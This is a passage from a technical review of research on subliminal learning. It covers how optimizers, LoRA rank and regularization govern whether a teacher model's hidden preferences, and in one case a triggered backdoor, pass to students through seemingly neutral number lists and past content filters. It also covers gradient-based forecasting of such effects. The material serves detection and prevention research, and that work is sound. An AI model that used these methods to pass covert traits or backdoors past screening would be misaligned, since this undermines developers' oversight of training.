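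Another model had screened the lists for references to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99, 97, 116, which spells "cat" in a common character code. Other models didn't pick up the preference for cats from the lists. When Blank and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on them, the share of cat answers changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. So the lists don't contain a message that any capable model could decode.

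A hidden trait can sometimes pass between models that aren't identical. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57% to 80%.

### The trait as a steering vector

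Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. A steering vector shifts a model's behavior when added to the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. On their account, the system prompt acts roughly like one fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns to add a similar vector to its own.

They define both vectors as average differences in activations, measured at the point where the model's reply begins:

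$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $x$ is a request to continue a list. The upper formula gives the difference caused by the cat prompt, and the lower formula gives the difference caused by fine-tuning. During training, the student's shift became increasingly aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$. But the cosine similarity between the two stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

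Interventions gave stronger evidence than this similarity. Students hardly acquired the preference when the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, and they did acquire it when the researchers replaced the prompt with the vector. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model made it name cats more often. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

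A vector that represents cats can help a model predict numbers because adding it changes the probability of every token, including digits. Blank and colleagues found that the original model's average loss on the teacher's lists was 0.727 per token and would have been 0.586 with the cat prompt. Without the prompt, adding half of $v_{\text{teacher}}$ at a single position in the text lowered the loss to 0.682, about a third of the way to 0.586. A student can therefore reduce its training loss by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

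But the student could also reduce the loss by memorizing the lists, or by learning which numbers the teacher favors without changing anything related to cats. The optimizer may influence which solution the student reaches.

### Removing parts of Adam

To separate the effects of momentum and per-coordinate scaling, Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students with Adam (both), RMSProp (scaling only), SGD with momentum (momentum only), and plain SGD (neither). Students trained with plain SGD did not pick up the preference, and the researchers concluded that language models need per-coordinate scaling for subliminal learning. Students based on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same contrast between Adam and SGD.

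Their explanation is that a small fraction of the LoRA parameters have far larger gradients than the rest and dominate SGD's steps. The part of the gradient that points toward the teacher's vector is weak, so it has little effect on those steps. Adam shrinks the steps for the large-gradient parameters, and the weak part can accumulate because its direction is consistent. The model with 101 parameters had the same problem, with one large gradient coordinate taking up almost the whole step.

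SGD still failed to pick up the trait when Blank and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until its final loss was similar to Adam's. They made this adjustment because the two optimizers ended with very different losses at equal learning rates, so SGD might have failed only because it trained too little. The result rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but it doesn't show that SGD fails at every learning rate. The trait might appear at a rate other than the one that matches Adam's loss.

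Feng and colleagues later found such a mismatch with AdamW. When the teacher preferred owls or dogs, the learning rates that gave the student the lowest loss on new lists were below the range in which the preference transferred. Anyone who chose the learning rate by that loss would have concluded that these preferences don't transfer.

### What a frozen scale can tell us

Adam's denominator corrects for lasting differences between parameters and also damps noisy steps. To separate these effects, Blank and colleagues ran Adam for one epoch and stored the factor $d_i$ by which it scaled each parameter's gradient. They then began a new run of SGD with those factors fixed:

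$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} - \eta\, d_i\, g_{t,i}$$

If a student acquires the trait this way, fixed differences between parameters are enough, and the optimizer doesn't have to track the current noise.

It would also mean that the trait doesn't strictly need an adaptive optimizer, as a change of variables shows. If we write each weight as $w_i = \sqrt{d_i}\,u_i$ and train $u$ with SGD, the gradient for $u_i$ is $\sqrt{d_i}\,g_i$. Then $u_i$ moves by $-\eta\sqrt{d_i}\,g_i$ and $w_i$ by $-\eta\, d_i\, g_i$, which is the step above. SGD with frozen scales is therefore ordinary SGD on the same model with rescaled weights, and the obstacle would then be the scaling that LoRA happens to use.

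In LoRA, only the matrix $B$ has a nonzero gradient at the first step. This may be one source of the imbalance, though the ablation doesn't show where the large gradients come from.

The paper describes a sparser version of the experiment in two ways, which may refer to two separate runs. In one, the 10% of parameters with the smallest factors, which are those with the largest gradients, keep their factors, and all other parameters share a single factor, the geometric mean. In the other, those 10% of parameters don't change at all, and the remaining 90% share one factor. Blank and colleagues report that the student acquired the preference even then.

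Taken literally, this last variant is plain SGD on nine tenths of the adapter. It takes only a list of parameters not to update from Adam, and nothing adapts once training starts. On either description, most parameters don't need separate scales, which resembles SlimAdam's result that Adam reaches a similar loss with 98% of them removed.

One weakness of these runs is that the stored factors came from a run of Adam on the cat teacher's lists. The factors record only the sizes of gradients, but those sizes could reflect which parameters matter for the trait. Repeating the runs with factors from a run on neutral lists would settle whether they do.

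Blank and colleagues also rotated the LoRA matrices separately in each layer to test whether the trait depends on how Adam treats the individual coordinates of the residual stream. A collapse after rotation would mean that the trait's alignment with those coordinates matters. They base their explanation on the frozen scales, not on this test, and acknowledge that they have no principled account of why scaling should be necessary.

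They limited the claim to language models from the beginning, because a much simpler network can pick up a hidden trait without Adam. In that experiment, also from Cloud and colleagues, a small network learns to recognize handwritten digits and has three extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same initial weights trains only to match those three outputs, and then recognizes more than half of the digits correctly. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect after even one step of SGD. Steering vectors don't explain this case. When Blank and colleagues let the student change only its bias terms, which amounts to adding fixed vectors, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

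### Language models that learn the trait with SGD

Several studies have since contradicted the claim for language models too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen model and lists from a teacher with a similar prompt. SGD and Muon transferred the preference about as well as AdamW, at a similar training loss. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result with those settings.

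*Subliminal Steering* made the signal stronger. Instead of giving the teacher a system prompt, it optimizes a vector that makes the model produce a target such as "owl", then adds this vector to the teacher's activations while the teacher writes the lists. Students based on Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi models picked up the teacher's preferences when trained with SGD without momentum. The experiments covered nine animals and eight longer statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", with four random seeds for each. For the statements, the paper measured the probability of the sentence, which rose but stayed low.

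This success is less direct evidence against Blank and colleagues' claim, because a steered teacher writes more informative lists. When Feng and colleagues repeated the steered setup with AdamW, the preference transferred about equally well at every LoRA rank from 1 to 256, whereas with lists from a prompted teacher, transfer depended heavily on the rank. The details of training seem to matter less when the signal in the lists is strong enough.

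In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the probability that Pythia-160M, a small model without any chat training, gave to an animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". Plain SGD transferred the preference both with LoRA and when it trained all of the model's weights. Training all the weights with SGD showed that transfer requires neither an adaptive optimizer nor a low-rank adapter. The students trained on 10,000 lists for 20 epochs in batches of 8, or 25,000 steps. Such long training also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary text, so the result is stronger evidence that transfer is possible than of how often it would happen in practice.

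They clipped the gradient to a maximum norm of 1, so their SGD wasn't entirely plain. But global clipping scales every coordinate by the same factor, so a weak coordinate stays just as small relative to a strong one.

SGD needed much higher learning rates than Adam in these experiments. *Subliminal Steering* used a rate of 0.3 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam on the Qwen model, a ratio of 1,500, and ratios from about 330 to 5,000 on the other three models. Feng and colleagues set the SGD rate to 3, which is 15,000 times the AdamW rate in the same comparison. Even at a hundred times Adam's learning rate, SGD would barely move the weights, and someone who tried nothing higher might wrongly conclude that the trait needs Adam.

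LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha/r$ makes it even harder to carry a learning rate from one study to another. Blank and colleagues set it to 4 in their main experiments, while the other Qwen studies set it to 1. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the first step of SGD changes that matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\,A^\top A$$

The factor appears twice in SGD's first step, once in the gradient for $B$ and once in the effect of $B$ on the output. Adam's first step ignores the gradient's size, so only the second applies. Raising the factor from 1 to 4 therefore makes the first step change the output 16 times as much with SGD, but only 4 times as much with Adam. As a result, a good learning rate for SGD in one setup can be far too high in another with the same model and rank.

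### SGD needs more varied data

Feng and colleagues found that whether SGD transfers a trait can depend on the number of distinct training examples, which may reconcile some of these results. They trained rank-8 students on lists from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats, and compared SGD and AdamW after 4,500 steps. SGD transferred the preference with 100,000 distinct lists, or about three passes over the data. With 10,000 lists and 30 passes, AdamW transferred it but SGD didn't.

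This comparison holds the number of steps fixed, so SGD's failure on the small dataset doesn't come from a lack of updates. But it covers only one animal and one rank, and SGD used only two learning rates on the repeated lists, 1 and 3. A finer search might have found one that works.

Nobody has explained why SGD in particular should need more distinct lists. The memorization example with 1,000 images suggests that SGD should do better on a small dataset, since gradient descent picked up less of the noise specific to each image than sign descent did. However, the true feature in that example was strong in every image, while the trait contributes only a weak component to the gradient.

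The results now look like this:

| Study | Student model | Source of the lists | Distinct lists and passes | Trait with SGD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted teacher | 10,000 × 2 | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted teacher | 10,000 × 3 | Yes |
| *Subliminal Steering* | Qwen2.5-7B and three others | Steered teacher | 10,000 × 4 | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Fine-tuned teacher | 10,000 × 20 | Yes |
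| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted teacher | 10,000 × 30 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted teacher | 100,000 × 3 | Yes |

The result from Nief and colleagues is an exception, because SGD succeeded with 10,000 lists from a prompted teacher. The lists themselves may be part of the reason. Nief and colleagues generated several datasets with different random seeds and found that the choice of dataset explained most of the variation in the preference, much more than the random seed of the training run did. A failure on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about an optimizer.

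Feng and colleagues point out that the lists in the dataset Blank and colleagues released came from shared random seeds. Sharing seeds correlates the model's choices across requests, so the lists vary less than independent samples would. If SGD depends on variety more than Adam does, this would hurt SGD more and could explain part of the failed replication. A direct test would have to compare SGD on lists generated with shared seeds and with independent seeds.

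Researchers can also miss an existing preference. Nief and colleagues found that a preference often disappears when the system prompt at test time differs from the one used in training. Their rank-8 cat students named cats in 39% of answers under Qwen's default prompt, which they had seen in training, but in only 2.6% with an empty prompt. Even with the training prompt, counting one-word answers is a crude measure. Many students in Feng and colleagues' study gave "Qwen" as their favorite animal but still put the teacher's animal into answers to everyday questions. The probability of the animal's name also starts to rise before the name appears in sampled answers, so a student that scores zero may have partly acquired the preference.

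### Low rank and heavy penalties strengthen the trait

AdamW transfers a hidden trait only under some conditions, which suggests that Adam's scaling is not the main cause. Feng and colleagues used AdamW to train students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats in 87% of its answers when trained with a rank-1 adapter, but in only 3% when all of its weights were trained.

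Nief and colleagues had instead found that the preference was strongest at a middle rank and weaker above and below it. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 or higher for eagles. They also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and called the effect an artifact of LoRA. But they had used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every rank, and lower ranks need larger learning rates when $\alpha = r$, as in their setup. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily up to rank 256.

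Among the learning rates at which the student still wrote coherent text, they chose the one that produced the strongest preference. That is the right way to test whether a trait can transfer at all, but it overstates the transfer a developer would get by tuning for the loss. For cats and dolphins, the decline with rank still appeared when they selected the learning rate by the loss on new lists.

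A low rank is a form of regularization, which means that it limits how freely training can fit the data. Feng and colleagues checked whether other forms have the same effect. They trained rank-128 students on 10,000 lists and added one of two penalties after each AdamW step. The L2 penalty is ordinary weight decay, and the L1 penalty moves each weight toward zero by a fixed amount:

$$\text{L2: } \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad\qquad \text{L1: } \theta \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(\theta)\,\max(\lvert\theta\rvert - \eta\lambda,\ 0)$$

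The student named cats in 0% of its answers without a penalty, 80% with the best L1 penalty, and 78% with the best L2 penalty. An ordinary rank-8 student did so in 62%.

Feng and colleagues tried very strong L2 penalties, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 1,000, where 0.1 is a common value for AdamW in pretraining. With $\lambda = 100$ and a learning rate of 0.0002, the penalty shrinks each adapter weight by 2% at every step. A given list comes up once in about 150 steps, and by then only 5% of its previous effect on the weights remains. A push that every batch repeats keeps building up, so a heavy penalty favors whatever is common to the whole dataset, such as the teacher's preference, over the details of single lists. This is only a plausible reading of the result, but it fits the steering-vector account, in which the trait is a weak push that never changes direction.

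The shape of the learned change also fits, because the L2 penalty made a rank-128 student's adapter use little more than one of its 128 available directions. Feng and colleagues split each update to a weight matrix into perpendicular directions and kept only the strongest. That direction contained 87% of the update's squared length, and a student with that direction alone still named cats in 72% of its answers.

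### More data can replace the low rank

Full fine-tuning can also transfer the preference if the student is trained on enough different lists. When Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists from the cat teacher, students acquired a strong preference for cats at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Transferring the dog preference by full fine-tuning took a million lists.

Repeating a small dataset works less well than training on a larger one. When Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 epochs, the students memorized the lists within a few epochs and stopped getting better at predicting new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at higher ranks it never reached the level that two passes over 25,800 lists produced. Feng and colleagues suggest that memorizing gets harder with every new list, while learning the teacher's overall tendency does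 not, so a larger dataset favors learning the tendency.

A simple trait can occupy only a few directions of a complicated update. After full fine-tuning on a million lists, one owl student named owls in 86% of its answers. The strongest direction in each weight matrix made up only about 1% of the update's squared length. But when the researchers kept only the top eight directions and scaled them up to the size of the full update, the student again named owls in 86% of its answers. The rest of the update had other effects or no visible effect.

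Regularization has a similar effect on other kinds of hidden influence. In one variant, phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and filters remove every answer that mentions its favorite subject. When the subject was Catholicism, a rank-2 student named it in 53% of relevant answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 14%. An L2 penalty raised a rank-256 student's rate from 26% to 52%. Readers can sometimes detect faint hints of the subject in these data, so the mechanism may be partly different.

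The student with the lowest rank doesn't always learn best. One teacher had a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students learned this rule best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues suspect that a trait needs a certain number of directions, and that lowering the rank helps only down to that number. They tested only one backdoor teacher, whose own adapter had rank 8, so they can't yet tell whether the trait or the teacher's adapter determines the best rank.

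### A trace of Adam in the model's history

The studies so far vary the optimizer during fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues came across an effect of Adam at the start of pretraining. To find out how similar a teacher and a student have to be, they used released copies of Pythia-160M that supposedly had different initial weights but were trained on the same text in the same order. Preferences transferred poorly between these copies.

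The checkpoints did have the same initial weights. But each copy had computed its first gradient from different random weights before these were replaced with the original model's, and Adam had kept that gradient in its running averages. The copies' first real update therefore had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original model's, instead of the expected value of nearly 1. By the end of pretraining, the copies were as far from the original as models trained on the text in a different order.

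One stale gradient in Adam's averages was apparently enough to separate two models that should have been nearly identical, and to weaken the transfer of traits between them. This effect is not specific to Adam's averages. When Tang and colleagues retrained the original model on different hardware, with the same initial weights and text order, the new model also diverged from the original, and preferences transferred between the two about as weakly. Small disturbances grow during pretraining, and Adam's state is one place where they can enter.

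### Which sense of "drives" survives

Language models do not always need an adaptive optimizer for subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues provide the best counterexample because they used the same Qwen model, prompted teacher and rank-8 adapter as the original experiments, though with a different number of lists, learning rate and LoRA scaling factor. The small Pythia models provide another counterexample, without LoRA.

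The successes with SGD also suggest why it fails elsewhere. A much higher learning rate helps in case A of the 101-parameter example but not in case B, so the large gradients seem mostly to use up the step rather than push the student away from the trait. Freezing the parameters with the largest gradients would help in both cases, so the variant that did this can't distinguish between them.

Blank and colleagues also use a weaker word, "facilitate", which fits the evidence well. With AdamW, the cat preference transferred from 10,000 lists at an ordinary learning rate. In the one comparison with equal numbers of steps, SGD needed more than 10,000 distinct lists, and 100,000 were enough. Per-coordinate scaling makes the trait easier to learn, and it reduces the amount of data needed more than the number of steps.

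It is less certain whether the choice of optimizer can also determine if a student ends up with the trait. This looks possible on a small, repeated dataset. Students trained with AdamW and SGD took the same number of steps on the same 10,000 lists, and only the AdamW student came to prefer cats. The loss-matched runs by Blank and colleagues also suggest this, since they produced two students that predicted the lists about equally well but had different favorite animals. A convincing case would require measuring the preference across the full range of SGD's learning rates and training long enough to see whether the difference disappears.

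Even then, the optimizer would be only one of several influences, and perhaps not the largest. With AdamW and the same 25,800 lists, the share of cat answers was 87% with a rank-1 adapter and 3% with full fine-tuning. A developer who switched to SGD to keep hidden traits out could lose that protection by collecting more data.

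## Can the gradients predict what a training run will amplify?

Developers want to predict which behaviors a training run will strengthen before they start it. In principle they can do this with gradients, because a small step changes a behavior's score by the inner product of the score's gradient and the step. Researchers who study the influence of training data have worked out most of this calculation, though usually to choose useful examples rather than to catch unwanted traits.

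### The recipe

The calculation starts with a score $B$ for the behavior, such as the log-odds of "cat" as the answer to a question about favorite animals. At each training step, one computes the gradient of $B$ at the current weights and multiplies it by the step the optimizer takes. For Adam, adding up these products over $T$ steps gives

$$B(w_T) - B(w_0) \approx -\sum_{t}\eta_t \sum_i \frac{\partial B(w_t)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\hat m_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}+\epsilon}$$

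AdamW's weight decay adds a similar term, with $\lambda w_{t,i}$ in place of the fraction.

The total can also be divided among the training examples if we treat Adam's denominators as fixed. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, and momentum only spreads each gradient over later steps, with weights that add up to 1. An example $z$ in a batch of $b$ therefore contributes about

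$$-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_i \frac{\partial B}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{g_i(z)}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Log-odds are a better score than the share of cat answers because a small step barely changes the share when cat answers are rare. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, the share rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, an increase of 4.6 in log-odds. At 2%, the share rises by only about 2 percentage points per unit of log-odds, so a straight-line extrapolation from that slope would have predicted a final share of 11%, even using the exact change in log-odds.

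The full sum requires the weights at every step, which exist only once the run has happened. With them, the recipe can be used to explain a finished run or monitor one in progress. A forecast has to use a substitute that takes less compute, such as the starting weights or a short trial run.

### What each shortcut loses

The most common shortcut is to forecast an Adam run from raw gradients. This weights each coordinate as SGD would, so the forecast can have the wrong sign when a large gradient coordinate opposes many small ones, as in case B of the 101-parameter example.

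Another approach is to replace Adam's step with the sign of each example's gradient, which avoids storing any averages. But taking the sign divides each gradient by its own size, while Adam divides by the parameter's typical gradient size. Suppose two parameters both have a typical gradient of 1, and one example's gradients for them are 5 and 0.01. Adam's scaling keeps the ratio of 500 between them, while taking the sign makes them the same size.

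A forecast based only on the first step misses any later changes in the gradients. With LoRA, it also misses one of the adapter's two matrices, because that matrix's gradient is zero at the first step.

Gradients for thousands of examples take up so much space that researchers usually compress them with a random projection, which mixes the coordinates. Adam's scaling acts on each coordinate separately, so it has to be applied before the projection, according to the documentation of the software library *dattri-LLM* (2026). Computing the scaling also requires Adam's running averages from the step at which the model trained on the example, so a developer who saved only the weights can't reconstruct it exactly.

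Predicting what would happen without a particular example is even harder, because removing it changes the weights, which changes all later gradients. Each later SGD step multiplies the example's effect along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.02, less than 2% of the effect remains after 200 steps.

### Does correcting for Adam improve the predictions?

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to Adam to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. They first trained a LoRA adapter for four epochs on a random part of a pool of 270,000 examples, saving the weights and Adam's averages after each epoch. They scored every example in the pool by comparing the step Adam would take on it with the gradient from a few examples of the target skill, then trained a model on the 5% with the highest scores.

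The match was measured by cosine similarity instead of the inner product, because short examples have larger gradients and would otherwise fill the selection. This improves the ranking but discards the size of each contribution, so the score can't predict how much a behavior will change.

The table shows average results on three benchmarks for Llama-2-7B.

| How the examples were scored | Share of the pool used for the trial run | Average score |
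|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 46.0 |
| Raw gradients | none | 46.2 |
| Sign of the gradient | 100% | 47.8 |
| Raw gradients | 100% | 49.7 |
| Adam's step | 100% | 50.5 |
| Adam's step | 5% | 49.3 |

With a full trial run, choosing by Adam's step gained 4.5 points over random choice, and choosing by raw gradients gained 3.7. Raw gradients did slightly better than Adam's step on one of the three benchmarks. Using only the gradients' signs did worse than raw gradients on all three, so sign descent is a poor substitute for Adam here, even though it explains much of Adam's training loss.

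The trial run mattered more than the correction for Adam. Raw gradients from the original model, taken before any fine-tuning, were hardly better than random selection for choosing data. Part of this shortfall comes from using one set of weights instead of four, since Adam's step with only one saved checkpoint scored 47.8 after the 5% trial run.

Benchmark scores after retraining test a forecast only indirectly. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with the actual effect of single Adam steps on a validation loss. Predictions from a formula that includes Adam's scaling had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects, compared with 0.843 for the raw-gradient formula. Their abstract gives 0.11 for raw gradients, but that figure appears to come from comparing the scores of separate Adam and SGD runs, which have different weights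 as well as different formulas.

One study estimated the value of each training example by retraining on many subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. This suggests that the optimizer strongly affects which examples matter, though some of the disagreement could be noise. Comparing two Adam runs with different random seeds would show how much.

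In a more practical test on a small language model, Ding and colleagues rewrote a training passage and tried to find the original among about 1,000 passages by its influence on the rewritten text. For heavy paraphrases, the original ranked 97th on average with the Adam formula and 193rd with the SGD formula. For new texts on a similar topic, it ranked 69th on average with Adam and 233rd with SGD.

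Effects are easiest to predict over a single step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions over the rest of a run. They left one example out of one training step, finished the training with AdamW and recorded how the loss on a validation example changed. They then measured how well two formulas ranked the training examples by this effect, using a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. Both formulas follow the effect through all later steps, but only one includes AdamW's momentum and scaling.

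| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

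The AdamW formula was better in all twelve settings that Deng and colleagues tried, including the six not shown here, and it roughly doubled the correlation for both language models. But a high learning rate lowered the correlation about as much as using the wrong formula did. Raising the rate twelvefold for the Llama model cut the AdamW formula's correlation from 0.665 to 0.276, so even that formula ordered the examples poorly.

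The errors also build up with time. The AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when they were used in the last few steps of training, but its rankings got worse for examples used earlier. Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of this error and found that it grows as $\sqrt{v}$ gets smaller. This makes weak features harder to predict, because Adam enlarges signals the most in coordinates where $\sqrt{v}$ is small.

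They then used the formula to choose training examples by their predicted effect several steps later. For the small digit network, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A developer forecasting where a run is heading would therefore need to update the forecast often, and more often at high learning rates.

### A better score need not match the optimizer

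If Adam's formula works best because it describes Adam, then a model trained with Muon should need Muon's formula. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle during pretraining by scoring the candidates for each batch according to the step that AdamW or Muon would take. It beat random selection by an average of 2.2% in accuracy over ten benchmarks. That comparison shows that the selection works, but it doesn't test whether matching the optimizer is the reason.

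*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) varied the training optimizer and the data-scoring formula separately. AdamW's formula chose the best data for training with AdamW. For training with a version of Muon, both AdamW's formula and raw gradients chose better data than Muon's own formula. Each result comes from a single run, and the Muon formula was a simplified one that only rescales the gradient. Still, a formula can evidently choose good data without describing the optimizer that trains on it.

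Sign-based optimizers are hard to forecast for another reason. Lion, for example, takes the sign of a mixture of its momentum and the new gradient. If a parameter's momentum is 1 and the mixture gives it a weight of 0.9, an example changes the sign only if its own gradient is below −9. Most examples therefore leave most of the step unchanged, and their scores are nearly equal. Selecting examples by Lion's formula improved the loss of a 124-million-parameter model by only 0.018, compared with 0.119 for AdamW's formula. A forecast that adds up small contributions describes Lion poorly, because one example usually has almost no effect and occasionally has an abrupt one.

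### A weak alignment in a digit classifier

None of these studies tried to predict a hidden trait, but Kitkana and Arora (2026) came close in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using the digit classifier from the original work on subliminal learning. They trained the student on the three extra outputs with images of random noise, and at each step compared the training gradient with the gradient of the loss on real digits. Because the score here is a loss, a positive inner product means that the step strengthens the hidden trait, digit recognition.

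Over 100 runs, the students reached an average accuracy of 55.3%. The alignment behind this was very weak, with the cosine similarity between the two gradients averaging 0.0075 and positive at 78% of steps. Two random vectors with about 270,000 entries, the number of parameters in this network, would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.002, positive or negative.

This weak alignment becomes a reliable predictor when summed over many steps. A forecast from one randomly chosen step would have the wrong sign about one time in five. But if the cosine varies around its mean like Gaussian noise, being positive 78% of the time implies a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the gradients also have equal length, then over the 300 or so steps of a run, the mean adds up to about 13 times the typical size of the accumulated noise.

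To test whether the alignment caused the trait, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the training gradient that pointed along the trait gradient whenever the two were positively aligned. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, about what guessing would give, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A milder penalty, which kept the student close to its starting outputs early in training, reduced the alignment for a while but left the final accuracy at 49.0%, so it delayed the trait more than it prevented it.

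The students trained with Adam, but the measurements and the projection used raw gradients. Per-coordinate scaling can make perpendicular vectors no longer perpendicular. If the trait gradient is $(100, 1)$ and the projected training gradient is $(1, -100)$, their dot product is zero and SGD leaves the trait unchanged. Sign descent moves along $(-1, 1)$ and lowers the trait loss by $99\,\eta$. The projection still worked, so Adam's scaling can't have restored much of the alignment in this network. The same check on a language model should use Adam's actual steps, because the gradients of LoRA parameters can be very unequal.

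The experiment also needed labeled digits to compute the trait gradient. The method can only predict a behavior that someone has thought of and written a score for.

### Forecasts from activations

Forecasting with steering vectors takes less compute and needs no gradients for the student. Blank and colleagues extracted the teacher's vector for each of 16 animals, added it to the original model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. Separately, they trained a student on number lists from each teacher. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between steering strength and the student's preference was 0.752. Steering could not induce a preference for four of the animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of those preferences transferred to the student.

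The peacock was an exception. Steering made the original model name peacocks often, but the student didn't pick up the preference in the usual two epochs. After ten epochs, it named peacocks at about the rate predicted from steering.

A trait transfers only if the student learns the vector and the vector changes the model's behavior. Blank and colleagues trained students on text from teachers steered with random vectors, and the students learned even these vectors, which have no recognizable meaning. Steering strength measures only whether the vector changes behavior. It is the same whether the student trains with Adam or SGD, so it could not have predicted that the SGD students in the same study would not learn to prefer cats.

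Tang and colleagues questioned even the link that Blank and colleagues had found between steering strength and transfer. In Pythia-160M, the two again had a strong rank correlation. But the teachers had learned their preferences through fine-tuning, with settings that left some much more biased than others. A strongly biased teacher yields a strong steering vector and also passes on more of its preference. Once Tang and colleagues controlled for the teacher's preference, they could no longer detect the link. The teacher's preference is also easier to measure than steering strength, since this requires only the probability of the animal's name.

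The result for the 16 animals could still hold despite this. Those teachers received the same kind of prompt and differed in the animal, so the strength of their preferences may have varied less. But steering strength is worth the extra effort only if it predicts transfer among equally biased teachers, and so far the evidence from Pythia is against this.

The teacher's preference doesn't fully predict the student's either. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to make teachers prefer bears, then trained students on the teachers' next-token probabilities. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but the student acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person made the student less biased even though it made the teacher more biased.

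Other forecasts start from the training data. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, one can run the training answers through the original model and measure how much further they lie along a trait's vector than the model's own answers. A large difference suggests that training will strengthen the trait. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the general task of estimating, from a base model and a training set, how likely the trained model is to show unintended behavior, such as bias or unsafe answers.

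That definition leaves out the training recipe. Feng and colleagues used the same model, lists and optimizer throughout, but their students came to prefer cats when trained with a rank-1 adapter and hardly at all when trained with full fine-tuning. A forecast computed only from the model and the data would be the same for both runs, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. It can still be useful to a developer who always trains the same way, but not for judging whether a change of optimizer is safe.

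### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task, is harder to predict than a fondness for cats. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A suitable score would be the average log-odds of a harmful answer over a harmless one, across a fixed set of questions unrelated to the training task.

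The narrow task may produce large gradients in a few coordinates, while every example also pushes slightly toward a generally malicious character in many others. If so, Adam should strengthen the broad behavior more than SGD does by the time both have learned the task equally well. If the task and the broad behavior instead depend on the same coordinates, changing the optimizer should make little difference. Researchers could find out which coordinates contribute by computing the score's gradient during an ordinary run, before training a second model.

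To confirm the prediction, one would fine-tune copies of the same model with each optimizer, tune the learning rate for each, and compare broad misbehavior at equal loss on the narrow task.

### What a forecast has to record

Because the answer depends so much on the run, a forecast is only testable if it specifies the run in some detail:

- the exact starting weights, the trainable parameters and, for LoRA, the rank and scaling factor;
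- the data, including the number of distinct examples, their order and the number of passes;
- the optimizer with all its constants, the learning rate schedule, the batch size, and any clipping or weight decay;
- Adam's running averages at every point where someone computes the forecast;
- the score, with the exact questions and system prompt.

The system prompt may look like a detail, but a preference can all but disappear when it changes, as Nief and colleagues found.

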